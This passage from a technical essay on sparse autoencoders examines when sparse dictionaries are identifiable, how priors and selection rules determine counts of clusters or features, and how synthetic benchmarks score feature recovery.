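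| Strengths a and c | Six features, two active | Nine combinations, one active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | Exact | Exact |
| 2 and 2 | Exact | Exact |
| 3 and 1 | Exact | Loses 20% of the squared length |

If all the strengths are fixed at 1, both dictionaries fit perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favors the nine combinations. More data of this kind would not change that. Varying the strengths of the color and shape together would not help either, because every blue square would still lie on one line.

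The nine-latent code fails when the strengths vary independently. If blue has strength 3 and square has strength 1, the closest it can get with one latent is 2 · blue + 2 · square. The squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, out of a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10. Activating more of the nine latents cannot remove the error completely, because each direction contains equal amounts of color and shape, and so does any weighted sum of them. Nine other directions wouldn't fix a code with one active latent either, because blue squares now fill part of a plane, which a finite number of lines cannot cover.

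Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions hold here. The sets containing blue pair it with circle, square or triangle, so they share only blue. With 16 examples of each combination, 144 in all, and a different ratio of color to shape in each example of a combination, the six features form the only six-latent dictionary that fits the examples with two latents active in each. The guarantee weakens if the dictionary is too wide. Their formula guarantees at least four of the six features in a dictionary of seven latents, at least two with eight, and none with nine.

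Uniqueness of the exact fit may not matter much for an SAE, because its reconstruction can be approximate. If each strength varies independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the nine combinations lose only about 0.5% of the squared length and still halve the number of active latents. Training with a strong sparsity penalty could easily produce these combinations.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

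The results so far mostly fix the number of active latents, and often the width as well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, let both vary. Their (m, k)-dictionary consists of m directions of length one and a function that gives each input at most k nonzero strengths, none of them negative. The matrix B of directions must satisfy

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is a stronger form of the spark condition. Two codes with k active latents each differ in at most 2k places, so different codes always produce different activations, and codes that are far apart cannot produce nearly the same one.

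Peng and colleagues assume that some (M, K)-dictionary reproduces the network's activation exactly on every input, and they call its features atomic. They call the atomic features K-rich if, for every set of K features, the strengths of those features on inputs where no other feature is active do not fit inside finitely many subspaces of dimension less than K. For K = 2, the strengths of each pair must lie on infinitely many lines through the origin. The colored shapes with fixed strengths fail this test because each combination gives only one line.

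Independent strengths fix this for the nine color-shape combinations that occur. K-richness, however, requires all 15 pairs to occur, including red with blue and circle with square. If no input has two colors or two shapes, Peng's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the example, though Garfinkle and Hillar's does.

A competing (m, k)-dictionary is efficient if it meets any one of these conditions:

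- It has the same width and the same maximum number of active latents (m = M and k = K).
- It uses fewer active latents (k < K), whatever its width.
- It is narrower and uses less than twice as many active latents (m < M and k < 2K).

According to Theorem 1, if the atomic features are K-rich, any efficient dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must be the atomic dictionary, up to order. So no exact dictionary has a smaller k, and any narrower exact dictionary must use at least 2K latents on some inputs. The theorem doesn't cover wider dictionaries with K or more active latents, so it doesn't rule out surplus latents.

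The proof relies on the fact that finitely many smaller subspaces cannot fill a larger one. Richness therefore forces the span of every K atomic directions to lie inside the span of some k of the competitor's directions, so k cannot be less than K. If the competitor has the same m and k, the spans must coincide, and intersecting them isolates the individual directions, as with the two planes above. A narrower dictionary requires a longer argument about matching directions one to one. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide computer-checked proofs in the language Lean.

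Theorem 1 and the theorems of Hillar, Sommer and Garfinkle assume that sparse features exist, so they don't prove that they do. Peng and colleagues point this out, and add that the conclusion is so strong that it could be evidence against the assumption. If there were only one efficient dictionary, you might expect every SAE to find it, yet SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents.

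### Why the most common features might come first

Peng and colleagues respond that an SAE probably has far fewer latents than the network has features, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. Their Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with m < M latents and at most K active. Such a dictionary doesn't have to be exact, but its mean squared error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size. The data must also meet three conditions:

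- Exactly K atomic features are active on each input.
- Whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least some minimum probability ρ.
- Strengths lie between 0 and 1, and for each set of active features their joint density stays between two positive bounds.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. The tail mass is the total for all features after the m-th:

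T(m) = p₍m+1₎ + p₍m+2₎ + … + p₍M₎

The dictionary recovers feature i if pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has a direction close to the feature's and that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs. Widening the dictionary shrinks the tail mass T(m), so more features meet the condition, starting with the most common.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would also need a word for "no sidewalk". That vocabulary is as large as one with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", and it needs longer descriptions.

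The guarantee is weak in practice. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is about p₁/m, and roughly the first √(m/C) features qualify. Even with C = 1, a dictionary of 10,000 latents would be guaranteed to recover only about 100 features. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i, which is close to the token frequencies that Shi and colleagues cite, then T(m) is about p₁ ln(M/m). With ten times as many features as latents, this is about 2.3p₁, so even the most common feature doesn't qualify if C is at least 1.

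The proof also has an enormous constant. Its main lemma shows that a learned set of latents lines up with a true set of features once the squared error on that set is small enough, but for K = 32 the error would have to be below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, and in simulations they recover many more features than it guarantees. The theorem gives a reason to expect SAEs to recover common features first, but whether real SAEs do so has to be tested experimentally, as Peng and colleagues did on two embedding models.

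Theorem 2 also assumes that the researcher has chosen the right K. If K is too low, the SAE may learn mixtures of features, as in the synthetic example from *Sparse but Wrong*.

### Features that break the assumptions

Features that always occur together violate the condition on ρ. If "thunder" and "lightning" were never active separately, we could recover only the plane that their directions span. Requiring nonnegative strengths would rule out some pairs of directions, but any pair in the plane that encloses all the data would still fit. If the two strengths also kept a fixed ratio, a single latent would represent both features exactly.

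Parent and child features overlap in one direction only. Every dog is a pet, so a "dog" feature never appears without "pet", though "pet" appears without "dog". For any λ ≥ 0,

a · pet + c · dog = (a + λc) · pet + c · (dog − λ · pet)

With a = 2, c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the right-hand side has a "pet" strength of 2.5 and a "dog" direction equal to the original minus half of "pet". The sum is unchanged, and the latents fire on the same inputs. The direction for "dog" is therefore not unique, even though the set of inputs on which its latent fires can be.

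Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for families of one parent feature and two child features. Their result guarantees that we can recover when each feature fires, but not its direction. It holds only if there are enough latents. With only two latents for the three features "pet", "dog" and "cat", the best choice is one latent for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets.

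The result also depends on the assumption that a child feature can be stronger than its parent. Suppose that "dog" always had the same strength as "pet" when a dog was present. One latent with the direction "pet plus dog" could then represent dogs exactly, and the "pet" latent could stay inactive for them. This code is sparser than the true one, but its "pet" latent fires on every pet except dogs, an error researchers call absorption.

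Some concepts don't have a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is. If a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle, eight evenly spaced latents with one active at a time lose about 5% of the squared length, and sixteen lose about 1.3%. The error keeps falling as latents are added, so the data don't determine how many there should be. Rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so the data don't determine their directions either.

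Peng and colleagues suggest that such curves are compatible with atomic features, because a few features with correlated strengths can produce them. This is true but only weakly supports atomic features, because the coordinates of any curve could be treated as correlated strengths.

### The best code and the code an encoder finds

Even if there is one correct sparse code, an SAE may not find it. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. An SAE's encoder computes its code in a single step, without refining it.

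An encoder can pick the wrong latents even when the sparse code is unique. Suppose three latents have the unit-length directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and let x = d₁ + d₂. The directions are linearly independent, so this code is unique. But an encoder that scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x gives d₁ and d₂ scores of 1 and d₃ a score of 1.2. If it keeps the top two, it includes d₃, which isn't active. A learned encoder could avoid the mistake here by inverting the matrix of directions, but no such inverse exists when there are more latents than dimensions.

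Theorems about SAEs therefore tend to need stronger assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a result by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover features when the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive dot product. An n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n such directions, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions, which leaves little room for superposition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and to exceed the number of dimensions. It proves that, under sparsity assumptions, the smallest set of features that accounts for the data is identifiable.

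*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a uniqueness result for TopK SAEs with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. If the encoder returns the right code for every sparse combination of latents, then no two such codes produce the same activation. SAEs trained on language models always have some reconstruction error, so this result doesn't directly apply to them.

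*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* allows for error. It proves that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if three conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct almost every input well.
- Their latents are close to perpendicular within the combinations that occur.
- Those combinations and their strengths are varied enough.

The guaranteed agreement becomes exact only as the error approaches zero. The paper's standard TopK SAE left about 17% of the squared length unexplained on Pythia-160m, so the guarantee may be loose there.

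The same paper used synthetic data to measure how much the encoder contributes to the problem. Each input combined 40 of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with positive or negative strengths. The researchers trained pairs of SAEs that allowed negative latent values. After matching, the two dictionaries in a pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but only 49% of the latents that either SAE activated on an input were active in both.

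The researchers then kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time and refits the strengths after each step. The overlap rose to 91%, so most of the disagreement had come from the encoders. A penalty that pushed directions apart made almost no difference by itself, but training SAEs with both the penalty and a five-step encoder raised the overlap to 99.7% and cut the error from 0.318 to 0.001.

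The improvement did not carry over to Pythia-160m. There, switching from the simple encoder to the five-step one reduced the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 53% to 38%. Activations from DINOv2, a vision model, showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training the larger encoder. Another possibility is that these activations are not sums of 40 out of 4,096 directions, in which case there may be no single correct code for a better encoder to find.

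## How assumptions and priors set the number of features or clusters

Most of the recovery theorems take the number of features as given, or at least the number active on each input. With real data nobody knows either number, so researchers use a rule to choose them. Every such rule assumes something about what a cluster or a feature looks like. Some also need a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. Two careful researchers who choose different rules or priors can get different counts from the same data.

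### Elbows and gaps

The simplest way to choose the number of clusters, K, in K-means is to run it with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, plot the squared error against K, and pick the K at the elbow, where the curve bends most sharply. The error should drop quickly until every real cluster has its own center, and slowly after that.

But the curve also bends when there are no clusters. Suppose the points lie evenly along a line segment. The best K centers divide the segment into K equal pieces, which leaves 1/K² of the variance: 100%, 25%, 11%, 6%, 4% and so on. This curve appears to have an elbow at 2 or 3. A common way to automate the choice is to rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 and pick the point farthest below the straight line that joins the ends of the curve. This method gives 3 clusters if K runs from 1 to 10, but 6 if K runs from 1 to 100.

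The gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001, adds a control. It also runs K-means on artificial points scattered evenly over a box around the data. If W(K) is the total squared distance from the points to their centers,

Gap(K) = average of ln W(K) on artificial data − ln W(K) on real data

The rule picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) minus an allowance for random variation. On the line segment, the real and artificial data look alike, so the gap stays near zero and the rule correctly gives one cluster.

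The number of clusters chosen depends on the box used for comparison. Suppose the points lie evenly around a circle. They form no clusters, but they also don't fill a square. As K grows, the error on the circle falls roughly as 1/K² and the error in the square as 1/K, so the gap keeps growing. Given plenty of data, the rule keeps adding clusters, because the gap shows only that the points don't fill a box evenly.

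### A prior over clusterings

A mixture model treats each data point as a draw from one of several probability distributions, called components. The components are often Gaussian, and each has its own weight. A cluster is the group of data points that come from one component. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, so the researcher seemingly doesn't have to choose a number. Any finite dataset contains points from only some of these components, and researchers report how many.

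Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe the prior as a rule for adding points one at a time. When point i arrives, it joins an existing cluster of m points with probability m/(i − 1 + α) and starts a new cluster with probability α/(i − 1 + α). Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, because the points are like diners choosing tables. The number α is the concentration, and the researcher has to supply it. After n points, the expected number of clusters is

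α/α + α/(α + 1) + α/(α + 2) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

For 1,000 points and α = 1, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. For α = 5, it is 5 × (1/5 + 1/6 + … + 1/1004), or about 27. The standard deviations are 2.4 and 4.6, so choosing either value of α makes the other's typical count very unlikely before looking at any data. The expected number also grows without limit as points are added, reaching 14.4 for α = 1 and 61.5 for α = 5 at a million points.

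### When one component gives several clusters

More data won't always overrule the prior. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves this in a very simple case, where all the data come from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has Gaussian components with the correct variance, a standard Gaussian prior on their means, and α = 1. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to 0 instead of 1.

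The reason is that the model barely penalizes splitting off a few points. Before seeing any data, the rule gives probability 1/n to the clustering that puts all n points together. The n clusterings in which one point sits alone and the rest stay together have a combined probability of 1/(n − 1), which is slightly higher. Giving one point its own component makes the data less probable, but by a factor that approaches √2 at worst, so more data never rule out such splits. Miller and Harrison show that these splits alone prevent the probability of one cluster from settling above 74%. Splitting off two, three or four points adds further terms in proportion to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The sum of these terms grows without limit, which drives the probability of one cluster to 0.

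A second paper, Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), covers many other component shapes, including Gaussians in several dimensions. It proves a weaker result, that the probability of the true number of components does not converge to 1. The main cause seems to be what the prior implies about cluster sizes, rather than the growth in the expected number of clusters. If 1,000 points form exactly two clusters, the prior gives a 39% chance that the smaller one has ten points or fewer, whatever α is.

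The same paper describes software that biologists use to infer how many populations a species has, for example from the genes of 216 impalas, and notes that such studies may inform conservation policy. Miller and Harrison object to using Dirichlet process mixtures to count groups, not to the model itself. It can still estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, because the extra components can have almost no weight.

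Researchers often drop the tiny extra clusters. Miller and Harrison left open whether this recovers the true number of clusters, and the cutoff is one more setting to choose. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) has a more reassuring result about the groupings themselves, finding that in the single most probable clustering, the number of clusters covering any bounded region stays bounded as data accumulate.

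### Repairing the prior

One remedy is to put a prior directly on the number of components. The model in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) first draws that number, then draws the components' weights from a symmetric distribution. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that if the prior allows every whole number and the component shapes are right, the probability concentrates on the true number as data accumulate, for almost all parameter values. The model also makes very small clusters less likely. In its standard form, where all sets of weights are equally likely, the chance that the smaller of two clusters has at most ten of 1,000 points is 2%, compared with 39% under the Dirichlet process mixture. On simulated data from three Gaussians, this model settled on three clusters while the Dirichlet process mixture kept producing tiny extra ones, although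 the two estimated the overall distribution about equally well.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the true components differ even slightly from the assumed shape, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grow. They assume only that mixtures of the model's components can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired, plus some mild technical conditions that Gaussians meet.

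As a rough example, suppose a real cluster is slightly skewed, and describing it with two Gaussians instead of one raises the average log-likelihood by 0.001 per point. In one dimension, the second Gaussian adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), which carry a penalty of about 1.5 × ln n in Bayesian inference, where n is the number of points. With 1,000 points, the total gain is 1 and the penalty is about 10, so Bayesian inference favors one Gaussian. With a million points, the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is about 21, so it favors two.

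In gene expression data, Cai and colleagues found that the posterior seemed concentrated on one number of clusters at each sample size, but that number rose as they added data. Capping the prior at a maximum doesn't help, because the estimate then typically ends up at that maximum.

The other remedy keeps the Dirichlet process but gives α its own prior, as most practitioners already do. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this can be enough for the model to find the correct number of clusters as data accumulate. Even if every data point is the same number, a model with Gaussian components never becomes certain that there is only one cluster unless α has a suitable prior rather than a fixed value. With such a prior, the posterior for α moves toward 0 as data accumulate, which makes new clusters increasingly unlikely.

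The theorem by Ascolani and colleagues for more than one cluster requires components of the correct shape, each confined to a bounded interval, with centers far enough apart that the intervals don't overlap. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary Gaussian mixtures. The correction is also slow: the factor penalizing one extra cluster shrinks as 1/ln n, so going from 1,000 points to a million only halves it. Ascolani and colleagues expect that even a small error in the assumed shape would make the count diverge here too. I think this is the most important limitation for neural networks, since nobody has a good reason to believe that activations form exactly Gaussian clusters.

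### Features that can overlap

A data point belongs to one cluster but can have several features at once. The matching prior is the Indian buffet process, in which diners choose dishes instead of tables. Point n takes each existing feature with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier points that have it. It then adds a random number of new features, with an average of γ/n. The expected total after n points is

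γ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

| Prior | Average per point | Expected total, 1,000 points | Expected total, 1,000,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet process, α = 1 | 1 cluster | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Dirichlet process, α = 5 | 1 cluster | 27.0 | 61.5 |
| Indian buffet, γ = 1 | 1 feature | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Indian buffet, γ = 5 | 5 features | 37.4 | 72.0 |

In SAE terms, γ sets both the expected L0 and the expected dictionary width. With 64 features per token, the expected total for a billion tokens is only about 1,360 features, far fewer than the width of a typical SAE with that L0. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich describe a version with a second parameter that separates the two quantities. In Broderick's (2014) form, point n adds γθ/(θ + n − 1) new features on average. With γ fixed at 5, raising θ from 1 to 5 increases the expected total for 1,000 points from 37 to 135, while the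 expected number per point stays at five.

Papers that use such priors sometimes describe the resulting count as a discovery. In *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification*, Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2015) use a beta process, which underlies the buffet rule, and write that it infers the "correct size" of the dictionary. Yet they also note that two parameters of the prior control how many elements each input uses. They judge the method by how well it classifies images, but a dictionary of the wrong size could also classify them well.

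Mittal, Sajda and Paisley (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis*, likewise write that their model learns the optimal number of factors. They started with 75 factors for images of handwritten digits, and the trained model used only a small subset. Their prior settings imply an average of one active factor per image, and they report no results for other settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the data rather than the prior.

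### What a sparsity penalty assumes

SAEs have no explicit prior, but the L1 penalty is often read as one. Suppose an activation equals its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance s², and each latent value has a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b). Then the probability of a code z given the activation x satisfies

−ln P(z | x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/(2s²) + (|z₁| + … + |z_m|)/b + constant

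Multiplying by 2s² gives the SAE loss with λ = 2s²/b, so minimizing that loss finds the most probable code under this prior. A larger λ corresponds to noisier activations or weaker latents.

This prior is a strange description of sparse features. For latents that cannot be negative, it becomes an exponential distribution, which gives no probability to exactly zero. About 99% of its draws exceed a hundredth of the mean, so if 16,384 latents followed it, about 16,200 of them would be above that level on every input. The code contains zeros because it is chosen as the single most probable code, and the prior doesn't predict them.

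Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, objects more generally that the same penalized estimate can have several Bayesian interpretations. It may be the average of the plausible values under one prior and the most probable value under a quite different one. Gribonval and Machart's *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?* (2013) extends the argument from removing noise to a wider class of problems.

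For example, suppose z is either −1 or +1 with equal chance, and we observe a, which is z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The average of z given a is tanh(a). This average also minimizes (a − z)² + φ(z) for a penalty φ whose slope is 2(artanh z − z). The penalty is lowest at z = 0, so reading it as a prior belief about z would make 0 the most likely value, even though z is never 0.

Using an L1 penalty doesn't commit a researcher to believing that features follow a Laplace distribution, and a successful fit isn't evidence that they do. In practice, researchers usually tune λ until L0 looks reasonable, so their choice of λ reflects the sparsity they want more than a belief about the network.

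### The shortest description

Minimizing L0 alone favors ever wider dictionaries, up to one latent per data point. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing width and L0 together by description length. This is the number of bits needed to send someone the dictionary once, and then the active latents and their strengths for each activation. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits.

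Naming k active latents out of m takes log₂ of the number of possible sets:

- 64 of 16,384 latents: about 600 bits
- 32 of 131,072 latents: about 426 bits

The paper's simpler upper bound, k × log₂ m, gives 896 and 544 bits because it also includes bits for the order of the latents, which carries no information. Without those bits, and with 7 bits added for each coefficient, the totals are about 1,048 and 650 bits, so the wider dictionary looks better.

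That holds only if the two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. If the activations have 768 dimensions and the errors are Gaussian and equal in all directions, correcting the errors to a fixed precision takes an extra 384 bits each time the squared error doubles. The wider dictionary therefore loses its advantage of about 398 bits if its squared error is more than about 2.05 times the other's. This would happen, for example, if it left 21% of the variance unexplained and the other left 10%.

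Ayonrinde and colleagues apply their bound to GPT-2. An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 numbers directly needs 5,376. For a dictionary with one entry per activation, they give 13,993 bits, but this appears to be a mistake, since their own formula gives about 2,006. That lower figure assumes an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. If the dictionary covered only a billion tokens actually seen, naming an entry would take 30 bits. The reason to reject this dictionary is that sending it takes 5,376 bits per entry. The paper leaves these bits out of its comparison because they are negligible for a dictionary of fixed size and a large dataset.

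They also tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths at the same error. The widest and sparsest SAE learned latents that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest learned small fragments. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The result is appealing, but the researchers chose the error level, and nobody knows the true number of strokes.

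Description length can also reverse the preference for combined latents that appeared with the colored shapes. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and both. Counting only whether each latent is on:

| | L0 | Bits per input |
| --- | --- | --- |
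| Two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 |

Using three latents gives a lower L0, but using two gives a shorter description length. If A and B occurred together on 5% of inputs instead of 1%, three latents would be better on both measures, with a description length of 0.859 bits.

The bit counts here depend on encoding each latent separately. Both dictionaries carry the same information, so an ideal joint code for all the latents would need the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate encoding by arguing that people need to understand latents one at a time. That is a reasonable preference about explanations, but it means we can't use the rule to determine which dictionary the network uses.

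### Looking for a width at which dictionaries agree

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tried to estimate the number of features without assuming a prior over it. They reasoned that only one dictionary is correct, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways, so dictionaries of different sizes should agree most when the smaller one has the right width. To measure agreement, they found each smaller-dictionary latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the larger dictionary, then averaged these values.

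On artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, the agreement peaked at about the right dictionary width and penalty. Two other signs supported these values. Latents that never fired appeared once the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong, and the loss had a flat region near the best penalty. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports that other researchers reproduced the results on artificial data.

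On a small language model, the signs no longer agreed. Dictionaries of different sizes often had quite different latents, and there was no clear peak. Even the widest dictionaries had no dead latents, so the researchers suggested, with heavy caveats, that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream might have more than 100,000 features. This lower bound depended on the widest dictionary they had tried, much as a mixture model with a capped number of clusters ends up at the cap.

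One of the researchers later regretted publishing the figure because many readers took it too seriously. The researcher also strongly suspected that the dictionaries had not trained for long enough. In addition, the loss divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so wider dictionaries got a weaker penalty for the same total activity, which made it harder to find the right settings.

Even a clear peak would not have established the number of features. If colors and shapes always have the same strengths, repeated training runs could all find nine color-shape combinations instead of six features. The similarity measure also does not account for surplus latents in the larger dictionary, including duplicates, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge.

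### Reporting a count

A count means little without the choices that produced it. An honest report should state:

- **The rule and its settings.** These include α or γ for a prior, λ or k for an SAE, and the permitted error and bits per coefficient for description length.
- **The count expected before seeing the data.** If α = 1 gives 8 clusters and α = 5 gives 26, the data have contributed very little.
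- **The range searched.** An answer at the edge of the range is a reason to extend it.
- **The effect of more data.** Fitting a quarter, half and all of the data shows whether the count is still rising.
- **The assumed shape and any cutoff.** Readers need to know what counted as a cluster or a feature, and how many tiny clusters or dead latents the researcher removed.

An SAE's width and L0 also affect which latents training finds, so a defensible claim might be, "Of the five widths we tried, 16,384 latents gave the shortest description at 10% unexplained variance, and 900 of them never fired." The same experiment would not show that the layer has 16,384 features.

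## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Nobody can check an SAE trained on a real network against the network's true features. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on artificial activations built from features they choose. They know every feature's direction and when each feature is active, so they can measure how well an SAE recovers them.

### How researchers build the activations

Most synthetic data follow the same steps:

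1. Choose M feature directions of length one in a space of n dimensions, usually at random.
2. For each input, decide which features are active. In the simplest version, feature i is active with probability pᵢ, independently of the others.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature.
4. Multiply each active direction by its strength and add up the results.

The SAE trains only on these sums. Features interfere with each other more in a space with fewer dimensions, because the cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. That standard deviation is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768.

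### Three scores for recovery

The simplest score takes each true feature f and finds the latent direction closest to it:

recovery(f) = largest cos(f, dⱼ) over all latents j

Researchers average this score over the features, or count the features that score above a threshold such as 0.8. One latent can be the best match for several features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). One latent mixes them, with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the other matches neither, with the direction (0, 0, 1). The features score 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.7, although neither has a latent of its own.

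The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by pairing features and latents one to one. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (sum of |cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)| over the pairs) / (number of pairs)

In the example, one feature is matched to the mixed latent and the other to the useless one, so the MCC is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. If there are more features than latents, the unmatched features don't count. So a dictionary of 4,096 latents that perfectly matches 4,096 of 16,384 features has an MCC of 1. Its average nearest cosine over all the features would be about 0.35 in 768 dimensions, because the other 12,288 features are close to a latent only by chance.

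Both scores ignore when a latent fires. For that, researchers match each latent to a feature and compute two shares. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent's direction can match a feature's exactly even if the latent often fires on the wrong inputs. For example, if a feature is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 inputs without the feature, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72.

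### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE architectures on synthetic data with 3,200 features, which were random directions in 100 dimensions with strengths close to 1. In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 down to one in 300,000, with a long tail of rare features. Both versions had about 20 active features per input. The SAEs had the correct settings, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and a feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

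One of the four was a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each input from nested subsets of its latents as well as from all of them. This encourages general features to form in the smallest subset.

| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features (0.1%) | 297 features (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 features (0.1%) | 225 features (7%) |
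| Matryoshka | 1 feature (0.03%) | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies and 71% with long-tailed ones.

TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The number of active features varies across inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK seems better suited to these data because it lets the number of active latents vary too. BatchTopK's failure therefore probably comes from training rather than ambiguity in the data. The researchers guess that TopK's simpler rule is more stable here, but they did not test this.

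The true features with their true strengths would explain all of the variance, and the failed SAEs missed about a third of it, so the paper is generous in calling the reconstruction strong. Even a much better reconstruction would have proved little in this setting, because 3,200 new random directions, unrelated to the true ones, would explain roughly 90% of the variance in 100 dimensions. This figure assumes picking 20 directions for each input, one at a time, and always choosing the one that best fits what remains.

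With long-tailed frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, as the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues would suggest. The percentages in the table count rare and common features equally. If the features each SAE recovered were exactly the most common ones, BatchTopK's 297 features (9%) would account for about 60% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% would account for almost 99%. Which figure is the better measure depends on how much a researcher cares about rare features. For someone looking for signs of a rare but dangerous behavior, the relevant figure for BatchTopK is 9%.

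The abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2026, stated that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task even when reconstruction is strong", although an appendix contained the TopK results. The revised abstract describes the experiment more fairly. It limits the claim to three of the four architectures and concludes that good reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee recovery.

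According to the appendix, TopK's success was an artifact of the simplified setup, because on real activations a TopK SAE with frozen random parts scored about as well as a fully trained one. But that comparison mainly casts doubt on the scores used for real activations, and doesn't show whether TopK recovers the features in them.

### Features with hierarchy and correlation

Features in a real network are unlikely to be independent, so *SynthSAEBench* builds relationships between features into its data. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. Feature frequencies fall gradually from the most common to the rarest.

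Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one root feature, and every feature above the bottom level has four children, giving 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. A child can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent is active at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. This imitates parent and child features such as "pet" and "dog".

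The generator correlates features by drawing weakly correlated Gaussian numbers, one for each feature. A feature is a candidate to fire when its number exceeds a threshold that depends on the feature's frequency. The rules of the family trees then remove some candidates.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because the researchers assume that SAEs on language models are also too narrow. The researchers trained five architectures with L0 between 15 and 45, using five seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data poorly but had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88.

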